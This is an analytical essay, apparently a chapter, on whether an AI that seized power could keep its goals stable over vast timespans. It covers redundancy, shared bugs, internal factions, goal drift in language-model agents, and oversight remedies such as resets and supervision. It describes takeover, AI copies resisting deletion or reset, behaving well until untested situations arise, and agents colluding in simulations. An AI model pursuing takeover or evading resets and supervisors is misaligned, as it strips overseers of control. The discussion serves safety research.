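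An error in one step of a long calculation can spoil every step after it, so safe storage is not enough. The standard solution, which goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann in 1952, is to break the calculation into small steps, run each step several times on different hardware, and pass on only the most common result. If $k$ copies of a step reduce its chance of error to about $e^{-ck}$ for some constant $c$, a job with $w$ steps will contain about $we^{-ck}$ errors. To keep that number steady as the job grows, $k$ must grow in proportion to $\log w$, so the total work grows as $w\log w$.

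The number of copies needed grows slowly with the length of the job. If a single run of a step fails 1 time in 100, nine copies of each step give a million-step job about a 99 per cent chance of finishing without an error. A trillion-step job is a million times longer but needs only seventeen copies of each step for a 98 per cent chance.

Anchan and Sen report that the method also works when the unreliable components are themselves AI models. Meyerson and colleagues gave language models the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs between pegs, in a version that requires about a million moves. The models worked out one move at a time, voting on each until one answer was a set number of votes ahead. The system finished without an error. But each move was simple, so the models had few chances to make the same mistake as each other.

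A reader asked Finnveden how much space it would take to store a petabyte (a million gigabytes) for a billion years with less than a 1 per cent chance of error. He used a failure rate for ordinary computer memory of $1.5\times10^{-11}$ per bit per day and assumed that the computer resets every bit to the majority of its copies once a day. Without copies, a given bit has a 0.4 per cent chance of surviving the whole time. With three copies, almost every bit survives, but a petabyte contains so many bits that about a million errors remain. With five copies, the chance that the entire petabyte survives is about 99.99 per cent.

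Voting inside one computer doesn't protect against an earthquake, so he adds five sites in different parts of the world. He considers a 0.1 per cent chance of losing each site on any day too pessimistic. Even at that rate, the chance that at least one site always survives is about 99.96 per cent, if somebody replaces each lost site within a day. Keeping five copies at each of the five sites takes 25 times the original storage.

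The same reader asked whether a ruler might accept some risk to its values in exchange for the extra capacity. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files need this treatment, such as the minds of the main decision-makers. The factory AI could likewise keep 25 copies of its goal but only one of its delivery records.

These calculations assume that the sites fail independently and that a functioning civilisation keeps supplying electricity and replacing worn-out machines. Finnveden argues that the essential parts of that civilisation could run on hardware with the same protection. The calculations therefore show that random decay of memory needn't end an AI's rule, but not that the machinery doing the repairs will last.

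Finnveden and colleagues conclude from these arguments, and from others about keeping AI systems loyal and suppressing opponents, that such an institution could pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They claim that this is possible given enough investment, not that it is likely. They consider the arguments about preserving information and defending against disruption solid, but they are less sure that the AI systems would keep the right motives, because they can't list and exclude every possible source of drift.

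They are most confident that a society could be kept stable for millions of years on Earth, because a ruler could achieve that by letting nothing change. It could give up economic growth and new technology to avoid most situations that might test its goals. Over billions of years it would have to leave the Earth, and it might meet other civilisations. They think it more likely than not that a society could be made stable for a trillion years if it met no other civilisation.

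The risk from natural disasters is one check on these numbers. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation. If a ruling AI were equally vulnerable, it would have a 63 per cent chance of falling within a million years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that the AI would be much less vulnerable, since with nuclear power it wouldn't need plants. The worst asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions kill mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight and stops plants from growing.

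### Bugs that every copy shares

Redundancy preserves the AI's mistakes along with everything else it stores. Many older computer systems count the seconds since 1970 in a 32-bit number that will run out in January 2038. If a thousand identical systems have this flaw and nobody fixes it, they will all go wrong in the same second, and a vote among them will confirm the wrong date. Turchin and Denkenberger call such flaws "sleeping" bugs. The AI's first programmers may have accidentally left some in the code, and these might appear only very late, in conditions that nobody had tested.

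Testing can't find every bug, because each added component multiplies the number of possible internal states. A system with 300 switches has about $10^{90}$ possible settings, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that this difficulty might limit how far an AI can improve itself. They also expect an AI that still has rivals to take riskier shortcuts. A ruling AI no longer has to hurry, but it may still run on code it wrote in a hurry when it had rivals.

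Having differently designed systems vote is one way to avoid shared bugs, but evidence from present language models suggests that this helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models with no known connection.

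Voting can even be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3 per cent of the questions correctly, while the best single model managed 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong mostly chose the same wrong answer and outvoted those that were right.

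*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), about a mathematics competition for AI systems, gives a formula for how many independent votes a group of correlated voters is worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

With a correlation of $\rho=0.3$, eight attempts by one model count as only 2.6 independent votes, and no number of attempts can count as more than 3.3. Giving each attempt a different strategy didn't fix this.

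These experiments concern hard questions that models get wrong in similar ways, not hardware faults such as a failing chip. They also used models trained for other purposes, whereas a ruling AI could deliberately train each of its checkers on different material. More accurate models make fewer mistakes in total, but Kim and colleagues found that their mistakes are more alike, so a ruling AI shouldn't assume that it can multiply its checkers' error rates as if their errors were independent.

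A reader of *AGI and Lock-in* raised the same problem for reasoning about goals. Suppose that a civilisation exists to produce as much pleasure as possible, and one of its AIs finds a convincing argument that a new design would produce twice as much. The argument convinces the AI only because of a flaw in how it reasons, and the design actually produces something else. If all the AIs share the flaw, they will all approve the design. Finnveden largely accepted the point for civilisations that keep thinking about their values. He suggested that they repeat the reasoning under many conditions and have many AIs review it, and he guessed that a competent civilisation aiming for the truth would probably succeed.

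### Upgrades and code that copies itself

A ruling AI could repair its bugs by rewriting itself, but each rewrite may add new ones. Suppose one upgrade in a million introduces a fatal bug that the AI's tests miss. If the AI upgrades every week, it has about a 40 per cent chance of destroying itself within 10,000 years. Upgrading once a year lowers that chance to about 1 per cent. An AI that never upgrades avoids this risk but keeps its dormant bugs.

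Switching versions is also dangerous. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that a thorough rewrite means stopping the running version and starting another, and that the AI may lose control of its surroundings in between. Companies that run large computer networks usually avoid such gaps by upgrading a few machines at a time. A ruling AI could do the same, and keep the old version ready in case the new one failed. This works if the fault becomes apparent while the old version still has the power to take over.

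Some faults also spread. Turchin and Denkenberger cite Eurisko, an early program that improved itself by writing and revising its own rules. They report that a rule that copied itself made the program stop working, though its programmers could restart it. Inside a ruling AI, code that was good at getting itself copied could fill memory and take up computing time even if it did nothing for the AI's goal.

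Finnveden and colleagues think a careful institution could make this kind of evolution very unlikely. Biological viruses evolve because genes are occasionally miscopied, and selection favours the variants that spread best. Error correction reduces copying errors to almost nothing, leaving few variants to select among. It deals with random mutation better than with deliberate variation. Eurisko learned by producing new rules, and any AI that writes its own code also creates variation deliberately. Finnveden and colleagues allow for some variation between systems with different experiences, and rely on supervision and frequent resets to catch a bug that has begun to spread.

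### The halting problem

Turchin and Denkenberger's mathematical argument, based on Turing's theorem, is more sweeping. They write that because an AI is a computer program, nobody, including its creators and the AI itself, can predict whether or when it will halt.

Suppose a checker could always determine correctly whether any given program would eventually stop on any given input. A programmer could use it to build a program called Contrary, which takes the text of a program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. Contrary then loops forever if the result is "stops", and stops if the result is "runs forever". When Contrary receives its own text, it therefore runs forever if the checker's result is that it stops, and stops if the result is that it runs forever. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

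Turing therefore ruled out a single method that works for every program. That doesn't prove that there is a particular program whose behaviour nobody can work out, let alone that every AI is such a program. A program that counts down from ten and then ends will plainly stop. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues give examples closer to AI. A standard neural network always finishes because it performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications. A language model that writes until it produces an end marker might never produce one, so developers cut it off after a set number of steps. An agent that calls such a model repeatedly might also run forever, but a limit on the number of calls would stop it.

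Melo and his co-authors want AI systems that are certain to stop. A ruling AI could use the same technique for the systems it would want to run indefinitely. It could write a simple outer loop with no exit and give each task inside it a time limit. If a task got stuck, the loop would cut it off and start the next one. The AI could then prove that the program will keep running for as long as the hardware does, without solving the halting problem in general.

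However, such a program might run forever and do nothing useful. Rice's theorem, which generalises Turing's result, rules out a general method for checking any non-trivial property of what programs compute, including whether they serve a given goal. Melo and colleagues respond to this limit in the same way. Engineers can't check every possible AI, but they can start from components with a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which is pessimistic about verification, likewise accepts that these theorems don't make every restricted system or property hard to check.

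Another reason the theorem doesn't settle the matter is that Turing's machines have unlimited memory, and real computers don't. A computer with $M$ bits of memory can be in at most $2^M$ different states. Left to itself, it must either stop within that many steps or return to an earlier state and loop forever. In principle, then, anyone could find out whether it stops. The difficulty is the number of states, which is about $10^{301{,}030}$ for even a million bits. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) likewise argues that safety properties of a fixed, finite system can be decided, but that the work may be far too great to carry out.

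Melo and colleagues add that a complete check of this kind would require a much larger computer than the one being checked, and checking that computer would require a still larger one. A ruling AI that already used all the computers in the world couldn't check itself this way. After long training and thousands of rewrites, it might therefore be unable to predict its own behaviour. It could reduce the problem by keeping a few vital functions, such as restarting crashed systems, in small programs that it could prove correct. Turchin and Denkenberger hope for a similar "safe mode" that lets the AI recover from most bugs.

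### Tivy's argument that a ruler must split

Spreading the AI over many machines protects it from local damage, but also creates parts that could act against one another. Turchin and Denkenberger expect an AI with a less centralised, Internet-like structure to resist bugs better but be more prone to internal war. They describe how a routine test might start such a war. The AI builds an improved version of itself, tests it and decides to delete it. The new version, which may have about the same resources as the old one, resists deletion.

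Copies can also come into conflict without any change to their code. If the factory AI's goal is that sound products exist, two copies of it share that goal, and it doesn't matter to either which of them makes the products. But if each copy's goal is to make the products itself, each has a reason to take the other's machines. The wording of the goal is the same in both, but "itself" refers to a different copy in each.

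The writer Wolf Tivy argues that an AI ruler would become divided even if all its parts shared the same ultimate goals. His Palladium essay, *God Hates Singletons*, starts from the observation that people have never seen a fully unified agent. Human minds and states hold together fairly well while they pursue a narrow task against outside resistance, but fall back into disorder when the resistance ends. Human minds show that general intelligence is possible, but no similar example shows that an intelligent agent can permanently unify itself.

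According to Tivy, running the world forces an agent to create semi-independent parts, for two reasons. The first is uncertainty. A ruler might not know whether to base its economy on conventional industry or on self-replicating nanotechnology. If it can't settle the question by thinking, it has to build both and compare them. Each then takes up land and resources and gets in the other's way, and each has managers whose plans depend on its survival.

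The second reason is specialisation. A state's army, intelligence agencies, industries and large cities each develop their own politics. In the factory AI's empire, one system would run the mines and another the power stations. Both might have the same final goal of making more products. But the mining system needs more electricity, the power system needs more metal for its plants, and each has better information about its own needs than any other system has. Each can sincerely conclude that the final goal requires it to win a dispute with the other.

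Tivy argues that the centre cannot be counted on to settle such disputes, because the subsystems adapt to whatever rules it makes and in time capture the bodies that are supposed to govern them. A superintelligent dictator can govern from a distance and gradually lose touch, or it can take all the details into its own mind, where the same conflicts will break out again. Rules strict enough to prevent this would also stop the parts from doing their jobs.

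States face these problems too, but the threat of conquest by an enemy will make even a general and a minister who detest each other cooperate. A ruler of the world has no outside enemies, so its factions can gain power only at one another's expense. Tivy concludes that "taking over the world is fatal" because he expects these factions to compete and sometimes go to war, and in a war they would abandon every commitment that doesn't help them win. The ruler would then lose its original values as well as its unity.

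He supports his case with the theorems of Gödel, Löb and Tarski and the halting problem, which suggest to him that no consistent system can fully model its own consequences. This is the weakest part of his case because, as with the obstacle from Löb's theorem, an AI's parts may cooperate even if it can't prove that they will. His argument from politics doesn't depend on these mathematical results.

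### One goal, one interpreter and fixed rules

Finnveden and colleagues argue that a ruling AI's parts would not need interests of their own. Human officials care about their careers, their families and their own survival, and a state has to work around this. An AI government could give each of its systems only the government's goal. If that goal were to make more products, a robot army would disband once its soldiers' metal was more useful in the factories. Coups usually succeed because some of a regime's essential supporters start them or let them happen, so a regime whose essential supporters were all AI systems that shared its goal would not face coups of this kind. They also point out that many human regimes have been fairly stable even though the people who ran them were far from sharing the regimes' goals.

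This reply removes selfishness, but the mining and power systems weren't selfish. They disagreed about facts, and each had a limited view. The AI has another advantage over a human state, because two systems that want the same outcome have no reason to hide information from each other. They can pool what they know and let somebody else decide. The danger returns if the ruler trained each system to meet a local target, such as tonnes of ore, because the mining system may then want ore for its own sake. It might be hard to train competent specialists any other way.

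Systems that share a goal could also interpret it differently. Turchin and Denkenberger note that Christian countries fought one another in the Reformation, though all claimed to serve the same God. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a ruler with a complicated goal should avoid this by having one central interpreter. The other systems would try to do what the interpreter wanted and ask it when they were unsure. A supervisor could then check whether a system predicted the interpreter's answers correctly and was trying to follow them, which is easier than checking whether it understood every detail of the goal.

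Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares one version of the idea to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to settle disputes about the US constitution. The AI that first received the constitution would stay in storage, and the government would reload it to check its successors.

If the whole system depends on one interpreter, a fault in it can mislead every part. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore use several interpreters and have them resolve their differences before the system acts on the result. But interpreters that started as copies may share a fault and all misread the goal in the same way. The AI might then fail to pursue its original goal even though it hasn't split into factions.

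An interpreter also has to be close enough to consult. If the ruler spread across the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light-years wide, a distant colony could wait 200,000 years for an answer. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that the centre might be unable to stop a distant revolt because its order would arrive too late. A ruler that only wanted to outlive the Earth could settle a few neighbouring star systems, where messages would take a few years, but one that wanted the whole galaxy would need colonies that could keep its goal without help.

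Finnveden and colleagues think it could. Each colony would carry a perfectly preserved copy of the goal and a procedure, fixed before departure, for settling any differences when two colonies meet. The founders wouldn't have to foresee every dispute, because they could include a rule that always gives an answer, such as letting the older colony decide or drawing lots. But they couldn't guarantee in advance that a colony would still want to obey the rule when it went against that colony.

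Tivy's argument works only if useful subsystems inevitably acquire interests of their own, and no ruler can remove those interests without making the subsystems useless. His evidence comes from people and human institutions, whose members had such interests before they joined. The division would also have to be widespread, because a ruler whose loyal systems vastly outnumbered the others could put down a local revolt. Finnveden and colleagues need the opposite to be true, that a ruler can build highly capable systems that share its goal exactly or defer reliably to an interpreter. They suspect that enough time and effort could produce such systems, but they don't predict that anyone will succeed. An AI may also take over before it can build its own parts this way. Even if it can, those parts would have to keep the same goal while learning different things in different places.

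## Goals that change as the AI learns

A ruling AI could preserve its stored goal perfectly for a billion years and still drift away from it. Error correction keeps data intact and makes programs run as written, and Finnveden and colleagues rely on it for much of their case that an AI's rule could last. But they point out that it doesn't prevent changes that come from processing data correctly. An AI that works perfectly still learns, and what it learns may change its goals.

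An AI that rules the world can hardly avoid learning, because its mines run out, its machines wear in unexpected ways, and its subjects invent things. To keep pursuing its goal, it has to take in new facts and revise its rules of thumb. Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent preserves its goal, but this is little reassurance here, because the proof assumes that the agent knows which of its actions would rewrite its utility function. An AI that studies geology to find more ore, for example, has no particular reason to expect this to change its aims.

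### A goal in a file and a goal spread through a network

Suppose the factory AI keeps its utility function in a separate file. One part of the program predicts what each plan would lead to. A second part reads the file and counts the sound products in each predicted future, and a third picks the plan with the highest count. Learning changes only the predictions. When the AI discovers that a mine is exhausted, it changes its plans, but it still counts products in the same way. For an AI built like this, keeping the goal is mostly a matter of storing the file safely, which a few dozen copies can ensure. But the file must refer to "sound products", and the meaning of that term depends on concepts that the AI may revise.

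Present language models are neural networks, in which billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, together determine every output. Training adjusts the weights, but nobody decides which of them will hold facts and which will hold goals, so the models have no separate file for their goals. Finnveden and colleagues think people are similar, because human values seem to consist of many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought.

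A factory AI of this second kind might come out of training liking busy machines, disliking waste and tending to approve of anything that raises the product count. If it then governed the planet and spent a century dealing mainly with scrap, its dislike of waste might grow until it refused to make anything that wears out. This could happen without any malfunction, and without the AI ever deciding to change its goal.

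The total effect of many small shifts in the AI's goal depends on whether they point in the same direction. Suppose each year's learning moves the goal by a fraction $s$ of the distance between the original goal and one that the original AI would have rejected outright. If the direction is random each year, the goal typically ends up about $s\sqrt{T}$ of that distance away after $T$ years. If the direction is always the same, it ends up $sT$ away. With $s$ at one part in 10,000, random shifts move the goal about 1 per cent of the distance in 10,000 years, while steady shifts move it the full distance.

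A ruling AI's goals could shift steadily in one direction, because it would spend most of its time on the means to those goals. To make products, it might secure power stations and post guards around its computers, and it might come to value the power stations and guards for their own sake. Researchers call this intrinsification. People's aims also shift with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that these tendencies helped human ancestors to reproduce, and that developers who understood how training forms an AI's goals could reduce or remove them. An AI that took power with goals nobody planned would not have benefited from such work.

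In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) tried keeping an agent's commitments outside the neural network. The agent played ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. A language model proposed goals and experiments, while ordinary code decided what counted as established and kept the current plan in a separate store. The agent never abandoned its plan when it had this store, but departed from the plan at essentially every step when the store was removed.

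The contrast is less striking than it looks, because without the store the agent never saw the plan. The code still compiled the plan in the background, but only as a standard for comparison. The result also comes from one game, with two or three usable runs per version, and the agent never completed a level. It does suggest that code can hold an agent to a written plan. But a network would still have to interpret the file, and its interpretation could change as it learns.

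### Drift in language model agents

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The initial instructions gave the agent one of two goals, to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. As the simulation advanced, one quarter of trading at a time, the agent received emails from unhappy stakeholders and news of competitors' success. These messages all favoured the other goal, but none directly ordered the agent to change.

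To score the drift, Arike and colleagues compared each run with one in which nobody pressured the agent:

$$\text{drift}=\max(0,\ \phi_b-\phi_e).$$

Here $\phi_b$ is the share of its budget that the agent put into stocks suited to its goal when it was not under pressure, and $\phi_e$ is the share when it was. An agent that fell from 80 to 60 per cent would score 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions between 0.25 and 0.37. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

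A second test put the agent in a position like that of an AI that has just finished taking over. The agent's real goal was to cut emissions, but it first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. The longer agents pursued profit, the more they drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. Even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (word fragments), it invested its new money as its goal required.

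Agents were worse at undoing their earlier actions. Many bought the right stocks after the switch but failed to sell those left from the profit phase, although they had been instructed to. A factory AI with the same weakness would start making products after its takeover but never disband its army.

Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause. They replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token, which kept the original instructions just as far back. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance alone didn't explain it. They then kept the messages the agent had received but replaced its own replies with random text. The more random text the record contained, the worse the agents did afterwards. The agents seem to have been continuing the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

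Newer models drift much less on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran it on models released in 2025 and, for comparison, on GPT-4o mini. Over 30 steps of pressure, all the 2025 models showed essentially no drift, while GPT-4o mini drifted as before.

They then let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 steps, during which it drifted, and gave its complete record to a newer model, which ran the fund for another ten. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both resisted the pressure themselves, generally drifted further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, when allowed to reason at length first, usually recognised the correct goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned the fund to that goal. When the inherited record included a 32-step temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered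 within ten steps.

A model's own earlier actions can have the same influence. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed its instructions to require low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. The version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasoned at length switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to put insured patients first while messages and patients' deaths pushed them to go by medical need. Here most models recovered from a bad inherited record, and only Qwen3-235B kept drifting noticeably after taking over from an agent that had given in to pressure. Menon and colleagues think the main reason is that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. (A reader may feel that the drifting agents behaved better.)

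The models' weights stayed fixed in all these tests. The agents' behaviour changed because the record they were reading grew, and their goals came from written instructions, not training. The tests therefore don't measure how a network's own aims might slowly change as it learns, which would be a danger in an AI ruler that keeps learning. They do show that an agent can depart from a goal that is still written at the top of its record, and that a sound successor can copy the departure after reading what its predecessor did. A government of AIs that hand their work to one another would pass on records like these every day.

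### Runs of hours and reigns of centuries

Longer runs can go wrong without any pressure. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with 500 dollars, paid 2 dollars a day, and had to order stock by email, set prices and collect the money. It could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history but could write notes to itself. Most runs lasted five to ten hours and used about 25 million tokens. Each model had five attempts and one person had a single attempt, all without practice.

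| Manager | Average final worth | Worst run | Average share of run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Person | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, and couldn't stock the machine. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, then declared the business closed. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Breakdowns like this had no clear link to when the agent's history outgrew its memory.

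That agent stopped doing its job because it reasoned from a false belief, not because it had acquired a new goal. A ruling AI that broke down this way would also stop pursuing its goal effectively, but the goal would be intact, and correcting the belief might be enough to get the AI working again.

These results are from February 2025, and models have improved greatly since. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a successor test that covers a full simulated year and includes suppliers who try to cheat the agent. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a version in which three newer models ran competing machines for a year. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

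Running a larger business remains harder. In *MerchantBench*, a simulated year of running an online shop, the best AI ended with 27.3 per cent of the human participants' average assets. These totals don't show how much of the gap is due to drift, because an agent can also end up poor by buying the wrong stock. *AutoVend* (2026), another business simulation, makes the same point about judging agents by final outcomes alone.

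The evaluation organisation METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. The horizon doubled every four months on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure with tasks that take people far longer, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). A horizon of 24 hours would reach a century of uninterrupted human work after about fifteen doublings, which would take five years at the original rate.

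An AI with a time horizon of a century wouldn't necessarily keep its goal for a century. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI spends on it, and the AI starts each task afresh. The horizon is also the length at which the AI fails half the time, and a ruler would need to be far more reliable than that. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't report horizons for 99 per cent success because it would need many more tasks to measure them accurately.

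Suppose evaluators ran an AI through 1,000 separate simulated years and never saw its goal change. They could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the yearly chance of drift was below about 0.3 per cent. At 0.3 per cent a year, a ruler would have a 95 per cent chance of drifting within a thousand years. This calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same every year, but by its nine-hundredth year a real ruler would have learned centuries' worth of things that no test included.

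Short runs are good at exposing mechanisms that act fast, such as copying an earlier pattern, and at showing that better models or clearer instructions reduce them. They can't detect a shift of one part in 10,000 a year. A ruling AI could look for such a shift more effectively than today's evaluators because it could simulate millions of years, but it would have to invent the experiences in those simulations.

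### Going back to an earlier version

Finnveden and colleagues propose several ways to preserve a goal even if individual AI systems sometimes drift from it. They think it more likely than not that an institution using these methods could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. Their proposals are for an institution whose founders know their goals and have had time to build AI systems with the same goals. They explicitly do not address whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover, so applying their methods to an AI that took power with unplanned goals goes beyond what they claim.

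The simplest remedy is to store a copy of the AI before it can drift. Systems that do routine work return to a tested state at short intervals. When an important or unfamiliar decision comes up, the institution starts the stored copy, tells it what it needs to know, and follows its judgement. If every system returned to its original state once a decade, the steady drift of one part in 10,000 a year would never add up to more than one part in a thousand.

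But a reset also erases useful knowledge, such as what an AI has learned from managing one mine for fifty years. Finnveden and colleagues would let such systems keep their memories and have others supervise them. The stored judge has a similar problem on a larger scale. After ten thousand years, it would have to learn a lot of history and technology to understand the question, and that learning might change its goal too. Somebody would also have to write the summary it learns from. The trading experiments suggest that the summary itself could shift the judge's goal, since most of the newer models had kept to their goals until they read GPT-4o mini's record.

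A reset removes justified changes of mind along with drift. If the factory AI discovers that one of its alloys turns brittle after forty years, it has good reason to stop counting products made from that alloy as sound. After a reset, it will count them as sound again until somebody tells it about the brittleness.

An AI with unplanned goals could use this remedy without understanding itself or writing down what it wants, because it would only need to copy all its weights. However, it would have to act early and give the copy power over its later selves. If it waited until it had drifted, it would judge the remedy by its new goal and see the old copy as a threat. It might not want the remedy even at the start. A mind made of many habits and inclinations may regard its own growth as an improvement, as most adults do, and few adults would let their twelve-year-old selves overrule them. An AI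 that had come to value its own continued existence might also refuse to let anyone reset it.

Finnveden and colleagues add that if AI systems can be harmed, repeatedly resetting them might be a serious wrong. This concern would restrain a ruling AI only if the AI cared about such wrongs.

### Less-informed versions as judges

Some systems have to keep learning for a long time, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest having less-informed versions of the same AI supervise them. A researcher AI might spend years on a problem, while a copy that had spent only hours on it approved or rejected each new design. The supervisor would only have to stop catastrophic steps, not know whether every step was the best one.

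The supervisors could also search for short, accurate summaries of what the experienced system wants. If a less-informed version of the system reads such a summary and is confident that the experienced one has broken a rule it never wanted broken, the institution treats this as evidence of drift.

The factory AI shows how hard it can be to read that evidence. Suppose an experienced system proposes to melt down a billion finished products. Its utility is the number of sound products ever made, so destroying old ones doesn't lower that number, and their metal will make new ones. The proposal looks like a betrayal to a supervisor that has just started up, but the supervisor should agree once it learns the reason. Yet a system that had drifted into caring only about keeping furnaces busy could make the same proposal and give the same reason. The supervisor would have to find a case in which the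 two goals lead to different choices, such as one where melting products down yields too little metal to replace them.

Supervision uses computing time and limits how capable the supervised system can be. Finnveden and colleagues want testers that are at least as competent as the AI they test, so that they can recognise a harmful action and construct tests that the AI can't tell from real situations. An institution would build a stronger system in small steps and have many testers examine each decision. The testers would still miss some situations, such as one that unfolds over decades and takes too much computing power to simulate. A system that recognised such a situation could behave well until it arose.

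Current AI supervisors need training to be of much use. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) had one language model watch others search for information and intervene when they strayed from the question. The supervisor raised average scores on seven sets of questions by 1.84 points without special training and by 6.66 points with it. In a team of five specialised agents, the untrained supervisor made the results worse, while a trained one improved them by 5.34 points. Checking can also cause drift. Shen and colleagues describe verification agents that kept rejecting correct answers because they had put their own task of keeping out anything doubtful ahead of the team's task.

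The questions in those experiments had correct answers, but judging whether a change of mind is justified is more like judging a philosophical argument. METR's latest evaluation included a task of that kind, and according to Newsroom America, models were worse than people at scoring such arguments. This remedy depends on that ability, though models are improving fast and may catch up.

Supervisors might do better to look inside the network. Finnveden and colleagues suggest monitoring selected parts of a system's thinking for a change of goal, so that the supervisor never has to read the argument that caused it. *Goal-Drift Probes* describes a first step, using simple detectors that read the internal activity of a small model doing simulated household tasks. The detectors identified the model's current task with 83.4 per cent accuracy and, three steps before a failure, ranked a failing run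 above a successful one about 99 per cent of the time. Recognising one of a few known tasks is much easier than identifying an AI's ultimate goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that researchers still have no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

A ruler with unplanned goals would have some of the advantages that Finnveden and colleagues list for their institution. It would have no competitors, so it could use slow and wasteful methods of checking, and it wouldn't need its workers to be smarter than itself. But it would have to make its successors share its goals, a problem its makers failed to solve when they built it. It would also have to accept a veto from versions of itself that know less, which is hard to justify to an agent that trusts its own reasoning.

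### Hearing the arguments in a different order

People sometimes reach different conclusions depending on which argument they hear first. If an AI does too, at least some of its conclusions depend on chance rather than on the evidence. Finnveden and colleagues propose testing for this before any major decision by starting many copies of the original AI. Each copy would get the same facts and arguments, but ordered or summarized differently. The copies could then compare their conclusions and discuss what further copies should read.

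Of the remedies considered here, this one comes closest to distinguishing drift from a justified change of mind, because it uses a standard that the AI itself accepts. The copies agree that the order shouldn't matter, so a conclusion that changes with the order is suspect by their own standard. A majority vote among the copies removes much of the random drift, but it can't remove a weakness that every copy shares, just as it can't remove a shared software bug.

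Ten arguments can come in about 3.6 million orders, and twenty in more than two billion billion. The AI could try only a sample of these, but a modest sample would reveal any strong dependence on order. Bringing every copy up to date would take more work and is practical only for important decisions, so thousands of small decisions could still shift the goal in between.

A ruler might well adopt this remedy even if it had never thought about drift, because the same procedure catches ordinary mistakes about mines and power stations. It is less clear what the ruler would do with the results. Suppose its copies split evenly over whether repaired products count towards the total. If the AI's goal grew out of training, there may be no fact about which half is faithful to the original goal, because the question never came up in the factory. The AI would still have to pick an answer, and nobody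 could say whether its choice was drift.

### Halting inquiry

An institution can refuse to think further about an idea if it keeps dividing the copies, or if supervisors keep concluding that whoever has studied it is compromised. Finnveden and colleagues describe how this could escalate. The institution first settles the immediate question with a safe option that is probably not the best one. It then builds weak AI systems to recognise the idea and keep it away from the other AIs. A more fearful institution would stop all philosophy that might unsettle its values, including philosophy done by its subjects. The most fearful would also halt technological and social change.

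Stopping inquiry can preserve even an incoherent goal, as long as nobody has inquired far enough to notice the incoherence. But it doesn't distinguish good reasons for changing the goal from bad ones, and it makes permanent any error the goal contains at that point. Finnveden and colleagues concede that all institutions that keep doing philosophy might eventually arrive at much the same behaviour, for example if objective moral truths exist. In that case, only those that refused to inquire would keep their original values.

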